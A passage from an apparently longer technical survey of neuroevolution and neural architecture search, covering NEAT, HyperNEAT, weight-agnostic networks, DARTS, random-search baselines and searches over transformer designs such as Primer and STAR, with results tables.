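All the networks start with no hidden units, only direct connections from inputs to outputs with random weights. In each generation, NEAT tests every network, discards the worst and produces new ones from the rest. Most mutations change weights slightly, but two kinds change the topology:

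- **Add connection.** NEAT joins two units that had no connection, using a random weight.
- **Add node.** NEAT puts a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. If the connection from unit 2 to unit 4 has a weight of 0.7, NEAT switches it off and adds unit 5. It then connects 2 to 5 with a weight of 1, and 5 to 4 with a weight of 0.7. The new path does roughly the same job as the old one, so the mutation does little damage at first.

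NEAT can also combine two parents, which is difficult because equivalent networks can list their hidden units in different orders. Suppose two networks have the same three hidden units, one in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. They compute the same function, but a child that takes its first unit from one parent and the rest from the other gets either A, B, A or C, B, C, and so lacks one of the three units needed for that function. Ten hidden units can be listed in about 3.6 million equivalent orders.

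When NEAT combines two parent networks, it matches their genes by innovation number, without analyzing what either network does. Each new connection gets the next unused number, and offspring that inherit the connection keep its number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both new connections get the same number.

### One crossover by hand

This example uses two parent networks that Stanley and Miikkulainen drew. Units 1 to 3 are inputs, unit 4 is the output, and units 5 and 6 are hidden. Suppose parent B scored higher than parent A.

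| Innovation number | Connection | Parent A | Parent B | Child's gene comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | On | On | Either parent |
| 2 | 2 → 4 | Off | Off | Either parent |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | On | On | Either parent |
| 4 | 2 → 5 | On | On | Either parent |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | On | Off | Either parent |
| 6 | 5 → 6 | None | On | Parent B |
| 7 | 6 → 4 | None | On | Parent B |
| 8 | 1 → 5 | On | None | Neither parent |
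| 9 | 3 → 5 | None | On | Parent B |
| 10 | 1 → 6 | None | On | Parent B |

Both parents have genes 1 to 5, so NEAT picks each of these, with its weight, from A or B at random. A gene that is disabled in either parent has a 75 percent chance of being disabled in the child. The child also gets the unmatched genes of B, the fitter parent, but not gene 8, which only A has.

The child therefore has the same connections as B, with a mixture of both parents' weights. When one parent is fitter, crossover mostly mixes weights. It combines the parents' structures only when they are equally fit, because NEAT then also chooses the unmatched genes at random.

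### Sorting networks into species

A new connection usually makes a network worse until its weight has had time to adjust. To stop new structures from dying out immediately, NEAT groups similar networks into species. It measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of genes in one genome that are newer than any in the other, and D is the number of other unmatched genes. W is the average weight difference between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, but can be set to 1 if both have fewer than 20. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term contributes.

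For the two parents above, E is 2 (genes 9 and 10) and D is 3 (genes 6, 7 and 8). In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4 and the distance limit for belonging to a species to 3. If W is 0.5 and N is 1, the distance is 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2. These parents would probably belong to different species, so NEAT would rarely mate them.

NEAT divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species. It then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted scores, which equals their average original score. A new species with few members can therefore compete with a large one.

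### Balancing two poles

The main test was to balance two poles, one 1 meter long and the other 10 centimeters, hinged to a moving cart. A network had to push the cart back and forth so that both poles stayed up for half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, it received the positions and speeds of the cart and poles. In the harder version, it received only the positions and had to estimate the speeds from earlier positions, using connections that carry information from one step to the next.

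| Method | What evolves | Networks tested, speeds given | Networks tested, speeds hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Weights | 307,200 | Not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Weights | 80,000 | Not reported |
| SANE | Units for a fixed layout | 12,600 | Not reported |
| Enforced Subpopulations (ESP) | Units for a fixed layout | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding | Topology and weights | Not comparable | 840,000 |
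| NEAT | Topology and weights | 3,600 | 33,184 |

In the easier version, the difference between NEAT and ESP was not statistically significant, although NEAT's solutions were smaller, with at most four hidden units instead of ten. In the harder version, NEAT needed about a fifth as many tests as ESP. ESP often got stuck and had to restart with a new random number of hidden units, about four times per solution. Leaving out the restarts, the two methods were about equally fast.

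NEAT's advantage therefore came largely from not having to guess the right network size beforehand. Cellular Encoding also evolved topology but needed about five times as many tests as ESP, so evolving the structure did not guarantee a faster search. A fixed topology could solve both versions of the task, so these results are evidence about whether evolving topology is efficient, not whether it is necessary.

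Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT and tested it on the easier version. The averages below leave out the runs that failed.

| Version | Networks tested | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting topologies | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting topologies | 23,033 | 5% |
| No mating | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

The result without growth is weaker evidence for evolving topology than it appears. That version of NEAT began with ten hidden units, but ESP's fixed networks also had ten and solved the same task after 3,800 tests. Apparently NEAT's way of adjusting weights works badly in a network that large, while a better method of evolving them can succeed at that size.

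Mating mattered least. The version without species also started with random topologies, because otherwise no new structure would have survived. It should therefore be compared with the version that started with random topologies but kept species. Removing species increased the average number of tests by only 11 percent, but it made failures five times as common.

### HyperNEAT

NEAT's genome lists every connection, so it grows with the network. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) introduced HyperNEAT, which uses NEAT to evolve a small network that generates the connections of a large one.

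The units of the large network have positions in space, such as points on a grid. For each pair of units, HyperNEAT feeds both sets of coordinates into the small network and uses its output as the weight between them:

w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

NEAT evolves f, the function that sets the large network's connections, and scores it by how well that network performs. Two 50-by-50 grids of units can have up to 6.25 million connections between them, but the genome only has to describe f. The same f can also set the connections between two 100-by-100 grids, of which there are up to 100 million, without further evolution.

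This encoding makes repeated patterns easy to find. If f depends only on the differences x₂ − x₁ and y₂ − y₁, every unit gets the same pattern of weights around it, which is the weight sharing that convolution uses. Stanley and colleagues tested HyperNEAT on visual discrimination and food gathering. Some networks that succeeded at visual discrimination had more than 8 million connections.

But the search could reach only networks that a small function can describe. Zacharopoulos, Bekou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRON* that HyperNEAT favors regular patterns, and that its advantage shrinks when a problem needs irregular connections. People also still have to choose the layout of the units, which can determine whether the useful patterns are simple.

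### Networks that work without trained weights

NEAT and HyperNEAT evolve weights as well as connections, so their success doesn't show how much the topology contributes. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) tried to separate the two by searching for networks that work when every connection has the same weight, whatever that weight is.

The search starts with no hidden units and only some of the possible connections from inputs to outputs. A mutation can insert a unit, add a connection, or change the function that a hidden unit applies to its summed input. There are ten of these functions, including a sine wave, a step and one that reverses the sign of its input. The program tests each network six times, each time giving all its connections the same weight: −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 or 2. In 80 percent of cases, it ranks networks by average score and number of connections,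 preferring fewer connections. In the other 20 percent, it ranks them by average and best scores, so that larger changes have a chance to prove useful.

Gaier and Ha tried this on three simulated control tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart and balancing it, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a racing car. For the driving task, a separately trained network reduced the car's view to 16 numbers, so the evolved network didn't have to process images. The table compares the average scores of the best evolved networks with those of networks designed by people.

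| Task and network | Separate random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Racing, hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

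When all connections had the same weight, the evolved networks did far better than the hand-designed ones, so their structure already contained much of the skill. In the pole-balancing network, for example, three sign-reversing units took the cart's position as input and pushed the cart back toward the center.

Even so, the structure was not enough by itself. Performance collapsed when each connection had its own random weight, mainly because the weights' signs no longer agreed. Gaier and Ha had first tried to evolve networks that could cope with separate random weights. They once seemed to have succeeded, but only because a bug had given every connection the same random weight.

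The results also depended on which operation each unit performed. A unit that reverses the sign of its input has the same effect as a weight of −1, so the search could encode in the units some of the information that weights normally hold. The results are therefore evidence about architecture in the broader sense, which includes the choice of operations as well as topology.

After weight training, the evolved networks lost most of their advantage, scoring slightly higher on the pole task and slightly lower on the others. The walking network was still much smaller, with 210 connections instead of 2,804. On these tasks, evolving the structure replaced a lot of weight training and made the network more compact, but it didn't make the trained network much more capable.

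Gaier and Ha also evolved a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, after shrinking the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The network had 1,849 connections.

| Network and weights | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Evolved, random shared weight | 82.0% |
| Evolved, vote among several shared weights | 91.6% |
| Evolved, best shared weight | 91.9% |
| Evolved, trained weights | 94.2% |
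| Linear classifier, trained weights | 91.6% |
| Two-layer convolutional network, trained weights | 99.3% |

With one well-chosen weight shared by all its connections, the evolved network did as well as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights. Even after training, it made more than eight times as many errors as the small convolutional network. This didn't surprise Gaier and Ha, who wrote that matching convolutional networks would have been "an almost embarrassing achievement" because people had spent decades refining them.

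### Evolving only the weights

Two results from 2017 that are often cited in support of evolving topology came from evolving only the weights of fixed networks. As *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) recounts, Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could match reinforcement learning on standard tests. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a network's weights, then move the weights toward the changes that scored best. Felipe Such and colleagues found the weights of large networks with a genetic algorithm, which selects and mutates a population of networks.

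In both cases people chose the topology, so the results show that evolution can sometimes replace gradient descent for setting weights, not that it can find a better structure. They are at least as consistent with the view that a fixed network is enough for these tasks as with the case for topology search.

A direct comparison is more favorable to evolving topology. *TensorNEAT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared NEAT with four genetic algorithms that evolved only weights, including one based on Such's. Each method evolved networks to control three simulated robots, with 100 generations of 5,000 networks. The table shows the average scores of NEAT and the best weight-only algorithm, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

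| Robot | NEAT | Best weight-only algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 372 ± 1 | 371 ± 1 |
| Hopper | 2,354 ± 308 | 1,294 ± 90 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,481 ± 2,316 | 8,749 ± 1,441 |

NEAT clearly led only on Hopper. The weight-only algorithms all used hidden layers of 16 units and default settings, so they might have done better with another fixed size, as ESP had on pole balancing after restarts.

### Why it did not carry over to large networks

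One obstacle is the number of networks that evolution has to test. NEAT tested an average of 4,755 to learn XOR, which has only four possible inputs, and about 33,000 for the harder pole task. The MNIST search ran for 4,096 generations with 960 networks in each, or about 3.9 million candidates. These tests took little compute because the networks were tiny, but each candidate language model would need a training run that takes a lot of compute.

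Growth is also slow when it happens one gene at a time. At the mutation rates that Stanley and Miikkulainen used with their larger population, a line of descent gains about one connection every three generations, so it would need about 3 million generations to reach a million connections. HyperNEAT avoids this, but only for networks with regular patterns.

The lack of gradients makes the problem worse. A score for a whole network doesn't show which weights helped, whereas gradient descent computes a correction for every weight at once. In a network with n weights, a random change typically has about 1/√n of its length in the direction that improves the network fastest. That is a tenth for 100 weights but about 1/418,000 for GPT-3's 175 billion. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (Lin and Chen, 2026) also identifies searching directly for weights as a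 key weakness of NEAT on harder control problems.

Gradients can help choose a topology, but only from connections that already exist. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that leaves every weight in a standard network at its random starting value. The method scores each connection, adjusts the scores using gradients, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. This can find a good smaller network within the original, but it can't add new units.

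NEAT networks also run slowly on graphics chips (GPUs), which work best on full, regular tables of numbers. The networks' connections are irregular, so the chip has to compute the units one at a time and keep fetching values from memory. Different chips might run these networks faster, but evolution would still need as many tests and would still lack gradients.

### NEAT on modern hardware

Wang and colleagues' software, TensorNEAT, avoids the hardware problem for small networks by padding every network to the same size, so that a GPU can run the whole population at once. With 10,000 networks, 100 generations on HalfCheetah took less than five minutes, compared with about 42 hours for a widely used older program on a CPU. Not all of this 544-fold speedup came from the GPU, because TensorNEAT was also about nine times as fast as the older program on the same CPU.

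The padding limits how large the networks can get. In these experiments, a network could have at most 50 units and 100 connections. To run it, TensorNEAT builds a 50-by-50 table, and at least 96 percent of the 2,500 entries are empty. A network with a million units would need a table with a trillion entries.

Other researchers let evolution choose the topology and use learning to set the weights. Lin and Chen have each network adjust its weights while it is controlling a robot. Their simplest rule changes a weight by

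Δw = ηβrxy

where x and y are the activities of the two connected units, r is the reward, and η and β set the size of the step. If both units are active when the reward is positive, the connection gets stronger. On four standard control tasks, this scored higher than NEAT alone and varied less between runs. On several of them it was competitive with strong reinforcement learning methods. Lin and Chen also proved that the average performance of a simplified version approaches that of the best network available. But the proof assumes a fixed list of architectures, all of which the program tests in every round, so it doesn't cover a search that keeps inventing new ones.

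Each test takes more computation when the networks also have to learn. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), each of 150 networks trains by reinforcement learning for 100,000 time steps before the program scores it, so one generation takes 15 million steps of training. The offspring inherit topology and starting weights but have to learn everything else again.

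Some recent work changes where evolution starts or what it can alter. Zacharopoulos and colleagues begin with patterns from maps of protein interactions in living organisms, hoping that structures shaped by natural evolution will survive mutation better than random ones. Their method did better than the evolutionary methods they compared it with on three classification tasks and most of three regression tasks, all using small, standard datasets, but it used more computation. *NeuronSoup* (2026) describes networks in which signals take different amounts of time to travel, and evolution sets those times. Its genome has a fixed length with on/off switches, so evolution can remove structure as easily as add it.

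### Paths through trained models

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI used evolution with much larger networks by rearranging parts that were already trained. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), they started with three language models of 7 billion weights each, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. They wanted a model that could solve school mathematics problems in Japanese.

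One search kept the usual architecture and evolved how strongly to mix the weights of three models. A second search left the layers' weights unchanged and evolved the path that text takes through the layers of two models, so that it could pass from a layer of one model to a layer of the other.

Akiba and colleagues evolved a path through the 64 layers of two 32-layer models. If a path could use any layer or none at each of 60 steps, there would be 65⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁹, possible paths. The team reduced this to about 6 × 10⁵⁷ by listing the layers in order, repeating the list three times, and evolving an on/off switch for each of the 192 places. They also evolved numbers that rescale the signal between layers, because a layer may receive inputs unlike those it received in training. Removing this rescaling from the finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent.

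The path search tested 128 candidates in each of 100 generations, or 12,800 in all. This was feasible because the candidates could be tested on a set of problems without any training.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Better mathematics source model | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Path search alone | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Weight mixing alone | 52.0% | 70.5 |
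| Weight mixing, then path search | 55.2% | 66.2 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing weights, which didn't change the topology. The path search then added 3.2 percentage points, or eight more correct answers out of 250, but lowered the score on general Japanese. Akiba and colleagues tried different pairs and orders of models and reported the best result, which may make the path search look slightly better than it is.

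Evolution may still be a sensible tool for this kind of search. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict which candidate to try next, can choose mixing strengths as well as evolution does, with fewer tests. But it does poorly on paths, which involve many on/off choices.

### The largest networks and hardest tasks

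The combined model has about 10 billion weights, by far the most of any network here whose structure was partly evolved. It also showed the broadest skill of any of them, school mathematics in a second language. But people designed the transformer layers and gradient descent trained them, so evolution determined only the layers' order and how they were combined.

The largest networks evolved from almost nothing are HyperNEAT's, with just over 8 million connections, or about one for every 22,000 weights in GPT-3. Among networks where the program had to add each connection separately, the largest reported is probably Gaier and Ha's digit classifier, with 1,849 connections. The hardest tasks these smaller networks have mastered are walking, hopping and driving in simulation. Researchers have tried NEAT on more complicated games, and *NeuroPAL* (2025) applies it to large-scale strategy in StarCraft: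 Brood War, but that is one game rather than a wide range of tasks.

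## Neural architecture search and what it found

NEAT evolved connections and weights together, and it never scaled to large networks. In 2016, two researchers at Google popularized a different approach, neural architecture search, in which a program chooses the structure of each candidate network and gradient descent trains its weights. It soon produced image networks that beat hand-designed ones on standard tests, although later experiments traced much of that success to causes other than the search. Researchers now also apply it to language models, mostly to modify existing designs so that they take less computation to train or run.

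### The parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can produce. The search strategy is the method for choosing which of them to try next. The performance estimate is a prediction of how good a candidate is, usually made without training it fully.

Suppose a network has ten layers, and each can be a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution or a pooling layer, which summarizes small patches of the image. This search space contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 networks. If fully training each network takes an hour on one GPU, testing them all on that GPU would take nearly seven years. A search strategy that tries only 500 candidates, estimating each one's performance from five minutes of training, would finish in less than two days.

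People design all three parts and also choose the training recipe for the winning network, including how long to train it and how to alter the training images. A good final score can therefore come from the search space or the recipe rather than from the search.

### A controller that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. This controller, a small LSTM, output an architecture as a list of choices. For each convolutional layer, it selected a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers. The controller also selected which earlier layers would feed into each new one.

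A program then trained the proposed network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward, R, was that accuracy cubed. The controller's own weights moved in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log P(a)

Here a is the list of choices, P(a) is the probability the controller gave to that list, and b is a running average of past rewards. The gradient ∇ log P(a) points in the direction that makes the same choices more likely. If b is 0.78, the controller becomes more likely to repeat the choices behind a network with 94 percent accuracy, because its reward of 0.83 is above average, and less likely to repeat those behind a network with 90 percent accuracy, which has a reward of 0.73.

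The controller got only one number for each trained network, so it needed many networks. It tried 12,800 architectures, with 800 GPUs training candidates at the same time. The search took two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about 1,000 papers, but three to four weeks according to *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018). The total was therefore between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days, or 31 to 61 years on a single GPU.

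The best network had an error rate of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent. Two versions of DenseNet, a network designed by people, had errors of 3.74 and 3.46 percent. With the added filters, the network found by search roughly matched the human designs.

The same method produced a replacement for the LSTM's basic unit. A network using the new unit achieved a perplexity of 62.4 on a small collection of newspaper text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. A perplexity of 62.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 62 equally likely words. The new unit also slightly improved a large translation system that had been tuned for LSTMs.

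### Regularized evolution

Later searches covered a smaller space of designs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which introduced NASNet, used reinforcement learning to design two small modules, or cells, instead of a whole network. Copies of one cell keep the image the same size, and copies of the other shrink it. Researchers could search with a short stack of cells and then build a much larger network from the best ones.

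In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues used the same search space but replaced the controller with evolution. Each cell has five steps. A step takes two earlier results, applies an operation such as a convolution to each, and adds the outputs. A mutation changes either one operation or the source of one input.

The program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one, mutates the copy, trains it and adds it to the population. It then discards the oldest network, even if that network is the best. This may help because a network's accuracy depends partly on luck during training. If the program discarded the worst network instead, one that scored well by chance could stay for the whole search and leave many mediocre descendants. Because every network is eventually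 discarded, a design survives only if its copies keep doing well when retrained.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code and 20,000 networks per run. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning. Each run took about a week on 450 GPUs.

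The winning design, AmoebaNet-A, was the evolved network that briefly held the ImageNet record. With 87 million weights, it scored 82.8 percent. The best hand-designed network in the comparison had 80 million weights, did more arithmetic, and scored 81.5 percent. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights raised its score to the record 83.9 percent. The enlarged network led the hand-designed one by 2.4 points, of which 1.3 came with the evolved design at a similar size and 1.1 came from scaling it up.

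### Sharing weights between candidates

Training thousands of networks and throwing away their weights is wasteful. Pham and colleagues avoided this with ENAS, which puts all the candidate networks inside one large network. Each candidate uses some of the large network's connections and operations. If two candidates both apply a 3×3 convolution at the same place, they use the same weights for it.

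ENAS alternates between two kinds of training. It first trains the shared weights, using a different candidate for each batch of examples. It then freezes them and trains a controller to pick candidates that work well with those weights. At the end, it trains the controller's best candidate from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the search for cells took about 11 hours on one GPU.

Shared weights are a compromise between candidates, so they may not show how well any one of them could perform. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that an architecture can't reach its best performance while others keep changing its weights. In tests reported in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the candidates ranked first using shared weights had true ranks of about 15th to 19th. The shared-weight rankings gave some information about the candidates'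 quality, but not enough to identify the best one reliably.

### Turning the choice into a gradient

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller altogether. They let each connection in a cell use a weighted mixture of all the possible operations, which makes the choice between them something that gradient descent can adjust. For an input x, the mixture is

ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

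Each o is a candidate operation, such as a convolution, pooling or no connection, and αₒ is a number that training adjusts. The fraction turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If a connection has three candidates and all their α values start at 0, each operation gets a third of the mixture. If training changes the values to 2, 1 and 0, the shares become 67, 24 and 9 percent. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and drops the rest.

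This is called a continuous relaxation because it replaces a choice between separate options with numbers that can change gradually. DARTS adjusts the ordinary weights to reduce the error on one half of the training images and the α values to reduce the error on the other half. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the weights and α values together on all the images, the resulting networks did worse than those from random search, probably because the architecture had adapted too closely to the training data.

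The final step can also do harm, because training improves a mixture of operations but the finished network contains only part of it. The operations that are strongest in the mixture may not work best without the others.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and Pham and colleagues. Every network used Cutout, an extra training technique that blanks out a random square of each training image.

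| Network | Search strategy | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | None (designed by people) | None | 26.2 | 2.56% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent on a mixture | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76% |
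| Random baseline | Best of 24 random networks | 4 | 3.2 | 3.29% |

None of the networks found by search was clearly more accurate than the hand-designed network, but they had only about a tenth to a sixth as many weights. The computation needed for a search also fell about a thousandfold in a year, with little loss of accuracy. Either search strategies had improved greatly, or the choice of strategy didn't matter much.

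### Random search does almost as well

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, suspected that earlier comparisons had tested random search too little. Pham and colleagues, for example, had tried only one random pair of cells. Li and Talwalkar tested two stronger versions of random search in the DARTS search space.

One version trained many random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the process. It covered more than 700 networks in nine GPU-days. The other used weight sharing from ENAS without the controller. It trained the shared weights on random candidates, used them to score 5,000 more, and picked the best.

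| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Perplexity on newspaper text |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search, stopping poor candidates early | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

Random search with shared weights came within 0.07 percentage points of DARTS's error rate on images and did slightly better than DARTS on text. Those gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. A repeat of the text search gave a perplexity of 56.5, and the image error averaged 2.92 percent over six runs. A hand-designed LSTM with an improved output layer beat both methods on text, with a perplexity of 54.4.

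This means that the gradients and controllers added little to trying many candidates and keeping a good one. It doesn't mean that any network would work, since random search is still a form of search. The earlier finding by Real and colleagues that evolution beats random search doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because their runs were far longer and estimated performance differently.

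Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. In their rerun of DARTS, the network that ranked best of four after 100 passes through the data ranked worst after 600.

Kaicheng Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They compared several leading methods with random selection from the same search space and found that, on average, the methods did about as well as random selection. They attributed this to search spaces so restricted that most candidates were good, and to weight sharing, which ranked the candidates badly.

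### What the search space and training recipe contributed

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) measured how much the search itself contributed. For each of eight search methods on each of five image datasets, they compared eight networks that the method had found with eight random networks from the same search space, all trained with the same recipe. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random networks did better on average. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

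The researchers then replaced the simplest training recipe with the most elaborate one, and random networks from the DARTS space gained more than three percentage points in accuracy. That was more than four times the gain from the best search. Part of the elaborate recipe was scale, since it made the networks wider and trained them for 2.5 times as long. With that recipe, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15 percent accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record.

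The DARTS search space left little room for a search strategy to improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from that space, accuracy averaged 97.03 percent and ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56. The published DARTS result, 97.24 percent, is 0.21 points above that average. Retraining a network from a different random starting point changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder many of the candidates.

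The set of operations available inside each cell contributed little to the search space's strong results. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately crude set, including very large plain convolutions, lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people choose, made a much larger difference. Most of the search space's advantage probably came from the overall layout of the cells, which people also designed.

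Another experiment suggests that researchers had restricted the connections more than necessary. In the NASNet space, each cell takes input from the previous two cells, and each of its five steps has exactly two inputs. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) replaced these rules with random graphs. One of their methods, the Watts–Strogatz model, arranges points in a ring, connects each to its nearest neighbors, and then moves some of the connections at random. Each point became a small convolutional unit that added up its inputs and sent the result along every outgoing connection.

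Three of these random networks scored between 79.0 and 79.1 percent on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that used a similar amount of computation, scored 77.1 percent. Networks generated by the same random process scored very similarly, but average scores could differ clearly between processes.

The success of so many wirings is a problem for the view that intelligence depends on finding one particular wiring. It doesn't show that structure is irrelevant, because people still chose the convolutions, the stages at which the image shrinks, and the random process that generated the wirings. Xie and colleagues described this as a shift in human effort from designing a network to designing the process that generates networks.

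### Searching for a better transformer

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), the first major search over transformers, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le filled the initial population with copies of the human-designed transformer and evolved them. They scored candidates on English-to-German translation. Training on this task takes much longer than training on CIFAR-10, so they gave extra training only to candidates that had passed a series of thresholds.

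The search produced an architecture that mixed convolutions with attention and beat the original transformer on three translation tasks and one language-modeling task. A smaller version matched the quality of the original large transformer with 37.6 percent fewer weights. The improvement was largest at the smallest size, about 7 million weights, where the new architecture scored 0.7 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Because the advantage was largest in small models, it is less useful for a system that people intend to scale up.

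Two years later, Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many published changes to the transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They put every variant into the same codebase, trained it on the same web text, and tested it on tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions. Most changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either small, such as a different non-linear function in the feedforward layers, or developed in the same codebase. Some others that helped, such as mixtures of experts, also added many weights.

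These results apply to architectures designed by people as well as those found by programs. They suggest that many reported improvements came from tuning a new design for one setting. A search also does this when it scores every candidate with the same code and data.

*Primer* (2021), by So and colleagues including Noam Shazeer, is the strongest case for searching over language-model architectures. Instead of rearranging whole layers, the program could change the basic instructions that make up a transformer, such as individual additions and multiplications. Candidates competed to reach the lowest loss within a fixed training time. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain:

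- **Squared rectifier.** The non-linear function in the feedforward layers squares its positive outputs. A total of 3 becomes 9, while a total of −2 still becomes 0.
- **Short convolutions in attention.** Before attention compares positions, each number describing a token mixes with the same number for the two tokens before it. Neighboring words can therefore influence each other without using attention.

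At 500 million weights, Primer reached the same loss as T5, a standard design, with about a quarter of the training compute. At 1.9 billion weights, it matched a GPT-3-style transformer on tasks with one example in the prompt, using a third of the compute. David So and colleagues also found that Primer's efficiency advantage grew with training compute. The two comparisons above can't show that trend by themselves because they use different baselines. The advantage would also be smaller over a baseline that already had other recent improvements.

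Unlike most designs found by search, Primer included a change that other developers could copy in one line of code, which was to square the rectifier's output. NVIDIA used this squared rectifier in its Nemotron-4 language models. A person could easily have thought of it, but the search had tested it against many other equally simple ideas.

### Searching for new mixtures of layers

Recent searches often look for ways to combine attention with operations that need less computation. *STAR* (2024), by Armin Thomas and colleagues at Liquid AI, describes attention, convolution and several kinds of recurrent layer in one mathematical form. Each computes a table of numbers from the input and multiplies the input by it. This common form lets an evolutionary program encode a whole network as a string of numbers and swap different kinds of operation within it.

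STAR can select for several goals at once. When it searched for both quality and small size, it found language models that did better on standard tests than a strong transformer and had up to 13 percent fewer weights. When it searched for quality and low memory use, its models needed up to 90 percent less memory to store earlier tokens than a transformer, and up to 37 percent less than hand-designed hybrids.

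Liquid AI later used a modified version of STAR to design LFM2, a family of small models it released in 2025. The search measured speed and memory use directly on phone processors. The resulting design has 16 blocks, ten with short convolutions and six with attention. Its layer types were all already familiar, and the search determined their proportions and arrangement for a particular kind of chip.

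Meta's *Composer* (2025) searches over the order and proportion of attention and feedforward layers. It tests patterns in small models and extends the best ones to larger sizes. At 350 million to 3 billion weights, models with the new patterns had lower loss than those with the Llama 3.2 design, raised average accuracy on a set of tests by 1.1 to 3.1 percent, and trained and ran more efficiently. These models are small, so the advantage may not last at larger sizes.

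### Starting from a trained language model

The compute needed to train candidate architectures remains the main obstacle to searching for large models. One solution is to train a single model in the usual way, then search for ways to replace its parts with ones that need less compute. Sakana AI did something somewhat similar when it searched for new paths through trained layers.

*Puzzle* (2025), by Akhiad Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA, does this with Llama 70B, a transformer with 80 blocks. Each block can have one of six attention layers and one of nine feedforward layers, which include smaller versions and no layer at all. That makes 54 options per block and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models. Puzzle searches this space in three stages:

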